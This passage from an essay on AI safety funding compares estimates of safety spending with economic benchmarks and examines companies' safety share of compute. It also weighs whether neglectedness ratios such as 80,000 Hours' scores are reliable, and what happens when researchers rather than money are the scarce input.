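| AI count | Total | Share of $100 billion | Share of $300 billion (1 percent of GDP) | Share of $2.4 trillion (8 percent) |
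|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants, 2024 | $111 million | 0.11 percent | 0.04 percent | 0.005 percent |
| Narrow, 2025 | $566 million | 0.57 percent | 0.19 percent | 0.02 percent |
| Middle | $1.02 billion | 1.0 percent | 0.34 percent | 0.04 percent |
| Wide | $8.02 billion | 8.0 percent | 2.7 percent | 0.33 percent |

Even the wide count is a twelfth of the lowest benchmark, so if Jones's baseline is roughly right, spending falls short under every count. The counts leave out most spending on security and compliance, but that spending would have to exceed $90 billion a year to close the gap. If the risk is only 0.1 percent, however, the same model puts the best level of spending at zero. The dispute is mainly about how large the risk is and what can reduce it.

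Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give an even higher estimate. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, even if the risk is at the low end of AI experts' estimates, and they call underinvestment "colossal". Their comparison assumes that the payment removes the danger completely, so the figure is an upper limit on what safety is worth. A government would need evidence about actual programmes before treating it as a budget.

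### Whether a company lives up to its words

The dollar amount a company spends on safety is a poor test of its promises, because an AI company's total budget can grow tenfold in a few years. If a company spends $100 million of a $1 billion budget on safety, and later $300 million of a $10 billion budget, it can truthfully say that it tripled safety spending, although safety's share fell from 10 percent to 3 percent.

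A share is also a suitable measure if the worry is that safety research will fall behind capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of one AI lab and assumes that the growth of safety knowledge depends on the share of computing that goes to safety. But some useful research may need a fixed amount of computing, whatever the rest of the company does.

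The critic has to ask whether a safety share is a share of all computing or only of research computing. Gan's reference lab gives 50 percent of its computing to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers, so safety gets 9 percent of its research computing. Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research computing. Gan calculates from one leading lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73 percent of its computing costs were for uses other than serving paying customers. If that lab is Anthropic, whose filing Gan cites, and all of that 73 percent was research, safety would get about 4.4 percent of Anthropic's total computing.

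Gan also cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. The 6 percent figure covers only computing, while a research budget also includes salaries. If a company spent $4 billion on research computing and $1 billion on research staff, and 6 percent of the computing money and 20 percent of the staff money went to safety, the combined share would be 8.8 percent, which is closer to a third than 6 percent but still well short.

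Companies can also raise safety's share of their spending without doing more safety work, by relabelling other research as safety or cancelling a large training run, though a critic who wants slower development might welcome the cancellation. The fair way to judge a specific promise, such as OpenAI's 20 percent, is by its own terms, including which computing it covered and by when.

### Are the ratios too unreliable to use?

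The ratio of pandemic to AI safety spending ranged from 0.18 to about 2,070 across the 27 combinations, and a sceptic could conclude that nobody should use such a number. 80,000 Hours gives this view some support, as it recommends taking its own scores with "a lot of salt" and doesn't believe the largest differences they imply.

80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points stand for a factor of ten. It has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when total scores differ by at least four points, and it treats a difference of three or fewer as a close call. Switching between the narrow and wide counts of AI safety spending moves the neglectedness score by 2.3 points. Doing the same for pandemic spending would move it by 4.3 points if the scale extended past its $100 billion limit. Switching counts could therefore turn a close call into a confident ranking without any new information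 about either problem.

Inaccurate measurements help compare two problems only if the difference between the problems is larger than the whole range of counts. The usual defence of such measurements, which 80,000 Hours also makes, is that the differences are often large enough. For AI safety, the widest boundary and the grants expected for 2026 give a total of $9.3 billion. Climate grants alone total $134 billion, 14 times as much, so only a narrower climate count could reverse the order. The pandemic comparison fails the test because some combinations of counts put AI safety ahead.

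Spending totals alone don't show where a donor should give. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that, if returns are logarithmic, the share of a problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve rarely differs by more than a factor of 100 between problems. If so, a spending ratio above 100 would outweigh any likely difference in tractability between two equally important problems. The middle ratio of climate to AI safety spending is above 100 with the 2025 grants (131) but below it with the 2026 grants (58).

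### When money isn't the scarce input

Spending is a poor measure of effort if the field is short of something money can't quickly buy, such as trained researchers. Suppose 1,000 researchers each earn $300,000, and donors double the field's $300 million budget before anyone new can be trained. If the extra money all goes to raises, each researcher earns $600,000 and does the same work. A spending count would show that the field had doubled and make the next dollar look half as valuable, when that dollar might add almost nothing and another researcher might add a great deal.

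AI safety shows signs of this. Coefficient Giving titled a job advertisement "AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers", so even the people who give money away are in short supply. The reader who asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys feared that a sudden $100 billion a year could be worse for the world than no money at all, though this would depend on who spent it. Ideas may also be scarce. Cotton-Barratt's argument for logarithmic returns depends on having many separate problems to work on, and a field with only a few promising leads would run out of them sooner.

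Headcount and spending can give very different estimates of how crowded a field is. 80,000 Hours' crowdedness scale equates $1 billion with 10,000 full-time staff, or $100,000 each. If half of Anthropic's computing goes to research, its safety work costs about $608 million a year, or $5.1 million for each of the 119 people Glass.ai found working on it. That work looks about 50 times as crowded when measured by spending as when measured by staff.

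When the columns disagree, 80,000 Hours uses the one that makes the problem look most crowded, because it reasons that most of the resources are there. The rule is hard to apply correctly, and 80,000 Hours misapplies it in its own example. The example gives a score of 4 to a problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 staff, but the table gives 2 for $10 billion, and those two points represent a tenfold difference. The rule also suits donors better than people choosing a career, who need to know how many people already have their skills.

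But money can be exactly what is missing, as when a shortage of computing reportedly held back OpenAI's Superalignment team.

Time may also be scarce. In Gan's model, some safety knowledge can build up without any dedicated computing. The more knowledge builds up this way, the more there is to gain from slowing capability research and the less extra safety computing helps. A company that delayed a model for this reason might reduce the danger considerably, but the delay would not appear in a count of payments.
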